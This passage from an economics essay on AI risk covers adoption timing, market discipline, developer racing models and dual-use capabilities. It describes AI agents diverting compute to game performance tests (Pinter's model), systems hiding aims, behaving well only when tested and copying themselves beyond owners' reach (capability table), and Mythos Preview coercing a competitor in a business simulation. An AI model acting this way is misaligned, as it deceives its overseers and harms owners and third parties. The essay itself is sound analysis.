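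If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, so the damage grows faster too. Delay also sacrifices a smaller share of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

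Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a sector with little to lose itself adopts early even if it can do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

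They propose taxing use of the technology, with each sector's tax set at the expected damage that its firms ignore. Firms would pay before any disaster, so it would not matter whether they could pay afterwards. Since regulators may not know enough to set a different tax for every sector, a second-best policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record.

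The model covers the adoption of a technology that already exists and improves by itself, not its invention. For funding, it implies that customers start paying for AI too soon because they ignore harm to others. It also assumes that society learns about the dangers equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people could discover the dangers only through use, some early experiments would be worth their risk. The modeled disaster does lasting damage but does not end the economy, so the case for waiting might be stronger if extinction were possible.

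Other economists worry more about delay. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that markets usually reward innovation too little and that overly strict rules would make the shortage worse. Arrow made the first point long ago. Both this worry and the opposite one can be true of AI, because a firm that captures little of the benefit and pays for little of the damage may invest too little in useful products and still take too many risks with the ones it builds.

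### What market discipline can reach

Market discipline works when the people a danger would harm can penalize the firm for it. But customers react only to faults they notice, lenders care about harm that would stop the firm from repaying them, and courts usually act after the damage is done.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* compares several kinds of pollution to explain why AI is a hard case. Neighbours who dislike a bakery's noise can bargain with the baker. Air pollution across a city requires government rules. Global pollution requires agreement between countries, and if the harm comes late, politicians have little reason to act now. The danger from advanced AI is global and may come late, and experts also disagree about whether it exists.

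Competition may still discourage smaller kinds of misbehaviour, and two economic models from 2026 deal with how. One is about whether prices can restrain an AI system that wastes its owner's resources, and the other is about who in the supply chain pays for safety.

### When an AI agent works for itself

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers firms that let AI agents decide how to use computing capacity. An agent at a software company might use some of it to write software and some to find ways to pass its performance tests without doing the work. The owner knows the agent's goals but cannot directly control how it uses the capacity. This is a by-product danger because the owner pays for all the capacity to get software and gains nothing from the part the agent diverts.

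Each agent has an amount of capacity A. It diverts an amount b to the unauthorised task and leaves A − b for useful work. It chooses b to make the following sum as large as possible:

m × profit(A − b) + score(b)

The score is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, and each additional unit of diverted capacity raises it by less than the one before. The agent also cares about profit, perhaps because the firm's income pays for its computing. Profit counts only in proportion to m, the share of income that people can expect to keep:

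m = 1 − q + ρq

Here q is the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output, and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it. If q is 10 percent and ρ is 40 percent, people have a 90 percent chance of keeping everything and a 10 percent chance of keeping only 40 percent, so m is 94 percent. q rises as the agents collectively divert more capacity.

Prices discourage the agents from diverting capacity, even if no manager notices the problem. When all the agents divert capacity, employees have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI raise the profit from each additional unit of useful work. An agent that cares about profit then has a reason to return some of its capacity to the job.

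The common risk works against this. More diversion raises q and lowers m, which makes profit less attractive to the agents. Their test scores keep their full value, because an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income. Agents therefore divert more, which raises the risk again. This spiral would disappear if the disaster reduced the scores by the same proportion as the income.

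The two forces can balance at more than one level. Agents who expect little diversion expect firms to keep most of their income, so they find useful work attractive and divert little, while useful work seems pointless to agents who expect a lot of diversion, so they divert a lot. In one of Pinter's examples, diversion can settle at about 3 percent of capacity or at about 87 percent. A third balance, at 35 percent, is unstable because a small error in the agents' expectations would push them away from it.

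He chose severe conditions for that example, with a common loss destroying 99 percent of output. Under his formula, the chance of such a loss is roughly 14 percent even when diversion is low, and about 99 percent when diversion is high. Market discipline can therefore keep agents mostly at work and still leave the economy unsafe.

Firms may also buy too much AI capacity, because each ignores what its own agents add to the common risk. In another of Pinter's examples, people would be better off if all firms installed 14 percent less. With two industries, however, a small expansion in the right one can make people better off. For example, if device makers install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes scarcer and its price rises, which draws software agents back to useful work.

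Owners can pay to check what their agents do, but checking sometimes helps less than they expect. When every firm checks more, useful production grows, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable again. Pinter finds that a small shift of spending from new capacity to checking still makes people better off. This modestly supports pacing, since firms would install AI more slowly and control it better.

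To gauge how serious the problem is today, he asked four AI models to estimate the main quantities for an imagined population of software firms over one year. Their twelve central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 6.6 percent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common loss. In every case there is only one equilibrium, and the common risk adds very little to diversion.

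This is weak evidence that the problem is small. The AI models had already assumed that diversion would be low without the common risk, and the result mostly reflects that assumption. They were also judging the behaviour of systems like themselves. Some of their more pessimistic scenarios were far worse, and in two of the 36 the chance of a common loss was about 68 and 83 percent.

The model does not cover a full loss of control. People still own the firms, hire the workers and receive all the wages and profits. Agents never divert everything, because Pinter assumes that the last remaining bit of useful AI is always extremely valuable. He also holds the agents' aims fixed, and an agent that did not care about profit at all would not respond to prices. In most of the analysis, each agent is too small to affect wages or risk. When he lets one controller direct the agents of many firms, diversion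 may rise or fall, because the controller gains from pushing down its clients' wages but has more to lose from a common disaster.

### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

Most companies that use AI build their products on a model from another company. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a single model supplier that serves several competing application firms. In his example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the supplier's does not.

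The supplier first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, and then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, but some of those sales are taken from rivals and are not a gain for the industry as a whole. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

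They can even spend more than is best for customers and firms combined, but only if competition is strong. Tsoy measures how alike the firms' products are on a scale from 0 to 1, and his formula implies that this overspending takes at least three firms at 0.9 and eight at 0.5. However, his main measure of welfare does not directly include the harm that accidents do to customers. If it did, some of the apparent excess might be worthwhile.

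The supplier has a weaker incentive to invest in safety, even though its work makes every agency's chatbot safer. It earns a return on that work only through higher fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit when they bargain over those fees. Together the agencies might be willing to pay for a safer model, but each negotiates its own fee, so the supplier may invest too little. It invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by use. A legal minimum standard would also raise safety, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

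Tsoy considers everyday errors that firms can reduce with more training data and excludes catastrophic risks. Market discipline works on those errors because the agencies lose money when the chatbot fails and can do something about it. But frontier developers are in the supplier's position. They decide which dangerous capabilities a model has before any travel agency sees it, and an agency has little reason to pay to remove an ability that would never embarrass it in front of a customer.

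## Economic models of developers racing each other

A developer that fears a catastrophe may still go ahead if it expects a rival to do so, as in Grace's example. She treated the rival's behaviour as given, but in models of competition the rival makes the same calculation, so each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Economists look for an equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own choice, even though the result can be bad for all of them.

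### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

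Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, while at an enmity of 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A firm can have an enmity of 1 without hating its rivals if it cares only about its own value and the winner takes the whole market, because it would be worth nothing whether a rival won or everybody died.

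Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra 1 percent risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

safety = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. It rises with µ, because skill then matters more than the small advantage a team gets by skipping precautions.

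Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team cannot tell that it is weak or that the race is close. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness. When all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety if its lead is narrow, however capable it is.

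The third row is an exception because public knowledge is safer there than private knowledge. More teams usually raise the risk, but with an enmity of 0.5, a µ of 4 and private knowledge, going from two teams to five lowers it slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be a weak one.

In this model, the team with even the slightest lead is certain to win. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) allowed for luck and found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are close to decisive. Otherwise public knowledge is often safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard.

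### When the risk cancels out

All these teams consider the risk of disaster, even if they accept a lot of it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) makes the stronger claim that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy.

His model has two players, which could be companies or countries. The first to deploy a general AI system pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other player gets a share S. If the system is not safe, both players suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

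leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D.

For example, suppose the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, costs $100 billion to deploy, and would be worth $1 trillion to the leader and nothing to the follower. A catastrophe would cost each player $100 trillion. The leader then expects to lose $9.2 trillion and the follower $10 trillion, so each would rather lead. A player with no rival would deploy only if the system were worth more than about $11.2 trillion. Tan calls the range of values in which a player would deploy only because it has a rival the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly,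 the expected losses would be $99.2 trillion and $100 trillion, and leading would still be better by $800 billion.

### What the cancellation depends on

In Tan's model, each player chooses between deploying and letting the other deploy, with no option in which nobody deploys. If there were one, each player would get zero under it instead of losing $9.2 trillion or $10 trillion, so a player who trusted the other to hold back would hold back too.

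Tan defends the assumption by saying his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. But he assumes that a country that waits in the standoff survives, while a player that waits in the AI race sees its rival deploy, and much of the contrast comes from these two assumptions about the rival.

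A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, includes the missing option. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each does better by matching the other, whether that means holding back or going ahead. By the post's formula, an AI race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the winner's gain and D is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. With the figures in the trillion-dollar example, the threshold is about 1 percent, well below the 10 percent risk assumed there. The whole suicide region lies inside the stag hunt, because it consists of cases where deploying loses money on average.

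The cancellation also requires the leader's system to be exactly as safe as the follower's would have been. Suppose a player can get ahead only by skipping some tests, which lowers the chance that its system is safe from 90 to 89 percent. It expects to lose $10.2 trillion by leading and $10 trillion by following, so it waits. Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, but he compares the two payoffs as if deployment happened on the same date either way.

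A player's belief that its own system is safer can also increase its gain from going first. A player who believes its own system would be 91 percent safe and its rival's 90 percent safe gains $1.8 trillion instead of $800 billion by going first. Tan calls the extra trillion a "saviour premium". This premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most may be in the greatest hurry if they trust themselves slightly more than their rivals.

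Finally, a player must lose the same amount whoever causes the disaster. A penalty that only the leader pays would break this symmetry. Tan suggests making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. The penalty would have to be 2D to make the leader as careful as someone who counts both players' losses, and he admits that nobody could deposit that much if the disaster were global ruin. Sharing the prize would also work, because in the example a player guaranteed more than about 44 percent of the value would rather let the other go first.

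In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. In their model, two firms increase their profits by developing further, but this also raises the hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each can stop for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. At some level of technology, a firm developing alone would stop because the added risk would outweigh the added profit. Its rival knows this and can therefore stop first, confident that the other will follow. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that level in any equilibrium. The shared hazard still affects each firm's decision, because stopping leads the other firm to stop as well.

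This reasoning fails if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. If each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

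### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to choose pacing instead of stopping for good, a more extreme form of restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without being forced.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard of losing all future profit while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and there is no danger otherwise. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

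Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g, so their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any risk. At a discount rate of r, each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth:

pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard λ reduces the value of future profit in the same way as a higher discount rate:

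racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β)

which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

For example, if α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.25, all as yearly rates, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1.

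| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5 | Both |
| 0.30 | 6.67 | 2.86 | Pacing only |

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.1, the same level at which the firms start to prefer it. Below that, either firm would gain by racing, whatever its rival did. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 here. At a hazard of 0.15, both firms would be a third better off if they both paced, but they may keep racing because neither would gain by pacing alone.

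The two firms can get stuck racing because each loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together. When both slow from full speed to g, each loses 0.25 a year in growth from its own progress but regains 0.15 because its rival also slows. A firm that slows alone regains nothing. If it is the leader, slowing removes the hazard for a while, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.25. If it is level with a rival that keeps racing, slowing does not reduce the hazard at all, because the rival's system is now the most capable.

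A "low" hazard in this model can be very high by ordinary standards. Firms that race at a hazard of 0.05 have a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. They prefer this to pacing because they discount the future heavily and count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to others.

Firms may also start too late. If their systems are already above the threshold, they have to pause while safety catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.15, racing is more profitable for both firms if the pause would exceed about 1.3 years.

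### Hidden progress

A firm can break a pacing arrangement in secret if outsiders see only the models it releases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm develops for a fixed period before its rival can observe the result. A firm that secretly races during that period builds a lead. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, both move at full speed, so the lead never shrinks.

At a hazard of 0.15, the formula implies that the threat of a future race can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 28 months. At 0.11, just above the point where pacing becomes worthwhile, the limit is about five months. At 0.25 or above, the threat can sustain pacing whatever the delay. An outside evaluator working inside the company and reporting on unreleased models would shorten the delay, so firms that want to pace might benefit from inviting one in.

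### Why three developers hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the rush to develop frontier AI comes from competition. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each spend a fixed 5 percent of their computing power on safety work and divide the rest between serving customers and research into more capable models.

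In Gan's model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 5.8 percent chance. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of competition so that they choose to do so. The figures for the common rule follow from these and other assumptions, and none of them is a forecast.

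In a race among three developers, one that arrives a month later loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff to discounting and about 2.5 percent to worse odds of winning the main commercial prize. Waiting alone achieves only a third of the risk reduction that all three would achieve by waiting together, so a developer waits only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. A month's delay by all three reduces the group's expected payoff by only 0.25 percent, because one of them will still win the prize.

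The gap between 0.25 and 8.25 has two parts. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points. The other half point is an externality, because each developer ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two. Removing them one at a time gives a less lopsided picture:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
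| Contest but no externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest before the externality achieves 91 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring, while removing it after the externality achieves only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the externality reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to the prize.

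The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. If Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality would push developers past his assumed racing speed even without a prize.

His common rule nearly halts capability research. The developers still reach the end because their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A rule that delayed them by at most a year would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

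One developer's restraint achieves much less. If only one of the three adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, because they are still racing each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. It would fall to about 61 percent even if the others did not react, so most of the reduction comes from the restrained developer's own third of the danger.

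More safety work lowers the risk, but the developers use part of the extra safety to go faster. If all three put 25 percent of their computing power into safety, they raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent. The same safety share under a common rule would cut the risk to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

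Gan finds that if all developers published their capability research immediately, they would voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead and each one's work would move all of them closer to the danger. He acknowledges that real publications are delayed and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### More developers, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more competitors can make the race to build general AI more dangerous. Economists usually welcome competition because it lowers prices and encourages invention. In the paper's model, however, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the chance that the first general AI causes a catastrophe.

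They also identify a critical number of firms, above which each firm races even though it expects the AI to do it more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from building the AI. Dziuda explains in an article from her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning is close to Tan's, but here it depends on the number of rivals.

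Giving firms more money or chips always brings the AI sooner. It also makes the AI more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical number, but can make it safer if there are fewer firms, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A government that restricted chips in a market with few developers could therefore make the outcome worse.

Gan also finds that the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of developers. In his main calculation, two developers would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 percent, the most his model allows, and face an 81 percent chance. He assumes that an extra developer adds to the danger only by making the others go faster. Without that assumption, each developer may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases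 he calculated.

A merger that left fewer developers could slow the race but also make it easier to force others into submission, because exclusive access to powerful AI is one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes.

### What a lead is worth

The models differ on whether a shared danger can deter developers. In Tan's model, players ignore the danger because they cannot influence their rival, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms may respond to it because each can see what the other does and react. Shared risk therefore fails to deter a developer who is sure that its rivals will go ahead at the same speed and with the same care, but this does not hold for every race.

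They also seem to disagree about openness, but they consider different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are before making a single choice of safety level. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because in their model firms can change course when they learn what their rivals are doing. A public ranking of developers might therefore speed up a race that inspections would slow down.

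Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. They find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too, and that everyone may be better off. In Gan's model, developers respond weakly to a rival's restraint, and in some versions they speed up when one of them slows down slightly. Whether they slow down or speed up depends on how large the commercial prize is compared with the rest of each company's value.

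Much of this depends on how much a developer gains at its rivals' expense by being ahead. Armstrong's model represents this as enmity, Tan's as the follower's share, and Gan's as the odds of winning the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose α rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and β from 0.3 to 0.6. The firms gain as much as before when they advance together, but a lead now takes more business from the rival. They still prefer pacing at any hazard above 0.1, yet racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.4 instead of 0.25. At a hazard of 0.15, the longest detection delay at which pacing can be sustained falls from about 28 months to 13.

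Researchers could estimate this quantity from how much revenue a developer loses when a rival releases a better model, and how much it wins back when it catches up. Gan instead calculates it from the racing speed he assumed, so his result cannot show that real developers hurry because of the prize. At the fairly modest value he finds, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all were level. Under his assumptions, a race can therefore be this dangerous without a winner-take-all market.

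## Tests of whether useful and dangerous capabilities come together

Models of racing developers are built on the assumption that more capable AI is more dangerous. If that is true because the same training produces both useful and dangerous abilities, customers who only want software written would fund the dangerous abilities too, and nobody would have to pay for them separately. If the dangerous abilities need their own training, somebody has to decide to pay for it, and it is much less clear who would.

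Useful and dangerous abilities can overlap in two ways. The same skill can have both uses, such as finding flaws in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief. One kind of training can also produce several skills, as when a model that learned to write programs turns out to be good at breaking them. The table shows the first kind of overlap for all nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues. The customers in the table are illustrative and don't come from sales records.

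| Capability | Lawful customers | Harmful use of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using software flaws | Banks, cloud companies and software makers that repair their own systems | Breaking into other people's systems |
| Long independent work | Employers who want whole projects done | Running a large fraud with hardly any staff, or a misaligned system carrying out a plan of its own |
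| Automated AI research | AI developers | Building dangerous models faster than safety work can keep up |
| Help with weapons | Drug, vaccine and chemical firms | Making a disease or poison |
| Persuasion | Advertisers, charities, public health campaigns | Fraud and propaganda |
| Deception | Games companies, firms that train staff to recognise scams | Scams, or a system hiding its aims from the people in charge of it |
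| Political strategy | Election campaigns, lobbyists, diplomats | Planning a seizure of power |
| Situational awareness | Companies whose AI agents must work out what tools and permissions they have | Behaving well only during tests |
| Self-proliferation | Cloud operators, who pay for parts of it such as setting up servers | A system copying itself beyond its owner's reach |

The last row is the weakest case, because customers who pay for the separate capabilities have not asked for them to be combined. Deception is also a doubtful case. Few people want a model that lies to them, but a model that trains staff to recognise scams has to keep track of what someone else believes, an ability that deception also requires.

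Tests can show a model's abilities and how often it misbehaves, but not why anyone paid for it. Evidence about that has to come from the developer's goals, what it trained the model on and who bought access.

### Finding software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. Anthropic's security researchers called these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted by the blogger Rathod, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

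The British government's AI Security Institute has independently confirmed that Mythos Preview can carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers tell it to and give it network access. The institute has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, and two years before Mythos Preview the best of them could barely complete beginners' tasks.

The research group Epoch AI gathered results from about fifteen cyber tests and separated two skills, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning flaws into attacks. An attacker needs both skills, while a company repairing its own code mostly needs to know where the flaw is, although a working attack helps to prove it is serious. If Anthropic's account is right, general training produced a big improvement in the skill that defenders need less.

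None of these outside tests can confirm where the ability came from. Only Anthropic knows in detail what it trained the model on, and any company would rather say that a dangerous ability arose by itself than that it paid to develop it. A model trained on huge amounts of public code and text will also have been trained on a good deal of material about security, even if nobody gave it security exercises. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the security material, and compare the results.

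Still, Anthropic had other reasons to want the model. According to a risk report by Anthropic, its staff use Mythos Preview heavily for coding, producing data and other work by AI agents. Security customers came later. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations were among those with early access, and Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for it. Because of these credits, it is hard to say what the ability was worth to them.

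OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2026, when it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced a broad release in which only trusted testers would at first get the strongest cyber abilities. This is some evidence that buyers can get a useful product without the dangerous abilities, since most of Astra's customers were to get something closer to one of Carlsmith's fire-resistant tables. But the model still has those abilities, so the protection depends on OpenAI controlling who can use them.

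Cryptography is a less clear case because the developers went looking for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that researchers got with Mythos Preview by July, neither of which affected systems in use. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

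In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and newer standards based on different mathematics do not share them. By then both companies had told the American government, and they are restricting access to the findings.

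The companies say they test for this ability to learn what a model can do before they release it, and to give defenders time. Testing for an ability is different from training a model to have it, but the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did any special training. Either way, a developer with entirely protective motives has paid to discover weaknesses that an attacker would also want to know about. The companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks, which would be unnecessary if the useful and harmful skills were easy to separate.

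### Working alone for hours or days

Employers want AI models that can work independently for long periods, so this ability does not need to be explained as a side effect of pursuing others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its researchers give models a large set of mostly software tasks and rate each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

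In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the longest time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be between about 12 and 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity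 of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

A stronger objection from sceptics is that real work is messier than test tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while METR's chart gave Mythos Preview four hours at the same success rate. The estimates differ partly because METR measures task length by timing people with general skills, and an expert in the field may need only a tenth as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the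 models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

These results support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that poor reliability limits what customers can use, but they are less reassuring about misuse. A system that fails half the time can't run an employer's payroll, but it might satisfy someone who needs to succeed only once, because five independent attempts at even odds have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The real chance may be lower, since attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, and failed attempts may attract attention. Still, criminals may be able to use a capability before it is reliable enough for lawful customers.

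A model that is good at working independently can also do things its owner did not ask for. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes a simulation in which Mythos Preview ran a business. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. Some owners would be alarmed by this, and others would be pleased unless it led to trouble with a regulator. The test shows that the model would behave this way in a simulation, but not which kind of owner, if any, Anthropic had in mind.

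### AI that does AI research

Of the three abilities, automated AI research is the one developers have most clearly pursued on purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

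OpenAI hopes such a system would make advanced AI cheaper and help prevent misalignment. The company admits it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and says building useful research tools does not commit it to rapid self-improvement. So a leading developer is openly paying for an ability because it is useful, and Amodei wants outsiders to test that same ability for danger.

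A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how far OpenAI had got. The company estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The researchers responsible for the main stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every central idea. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some of these researchers had developed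 ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

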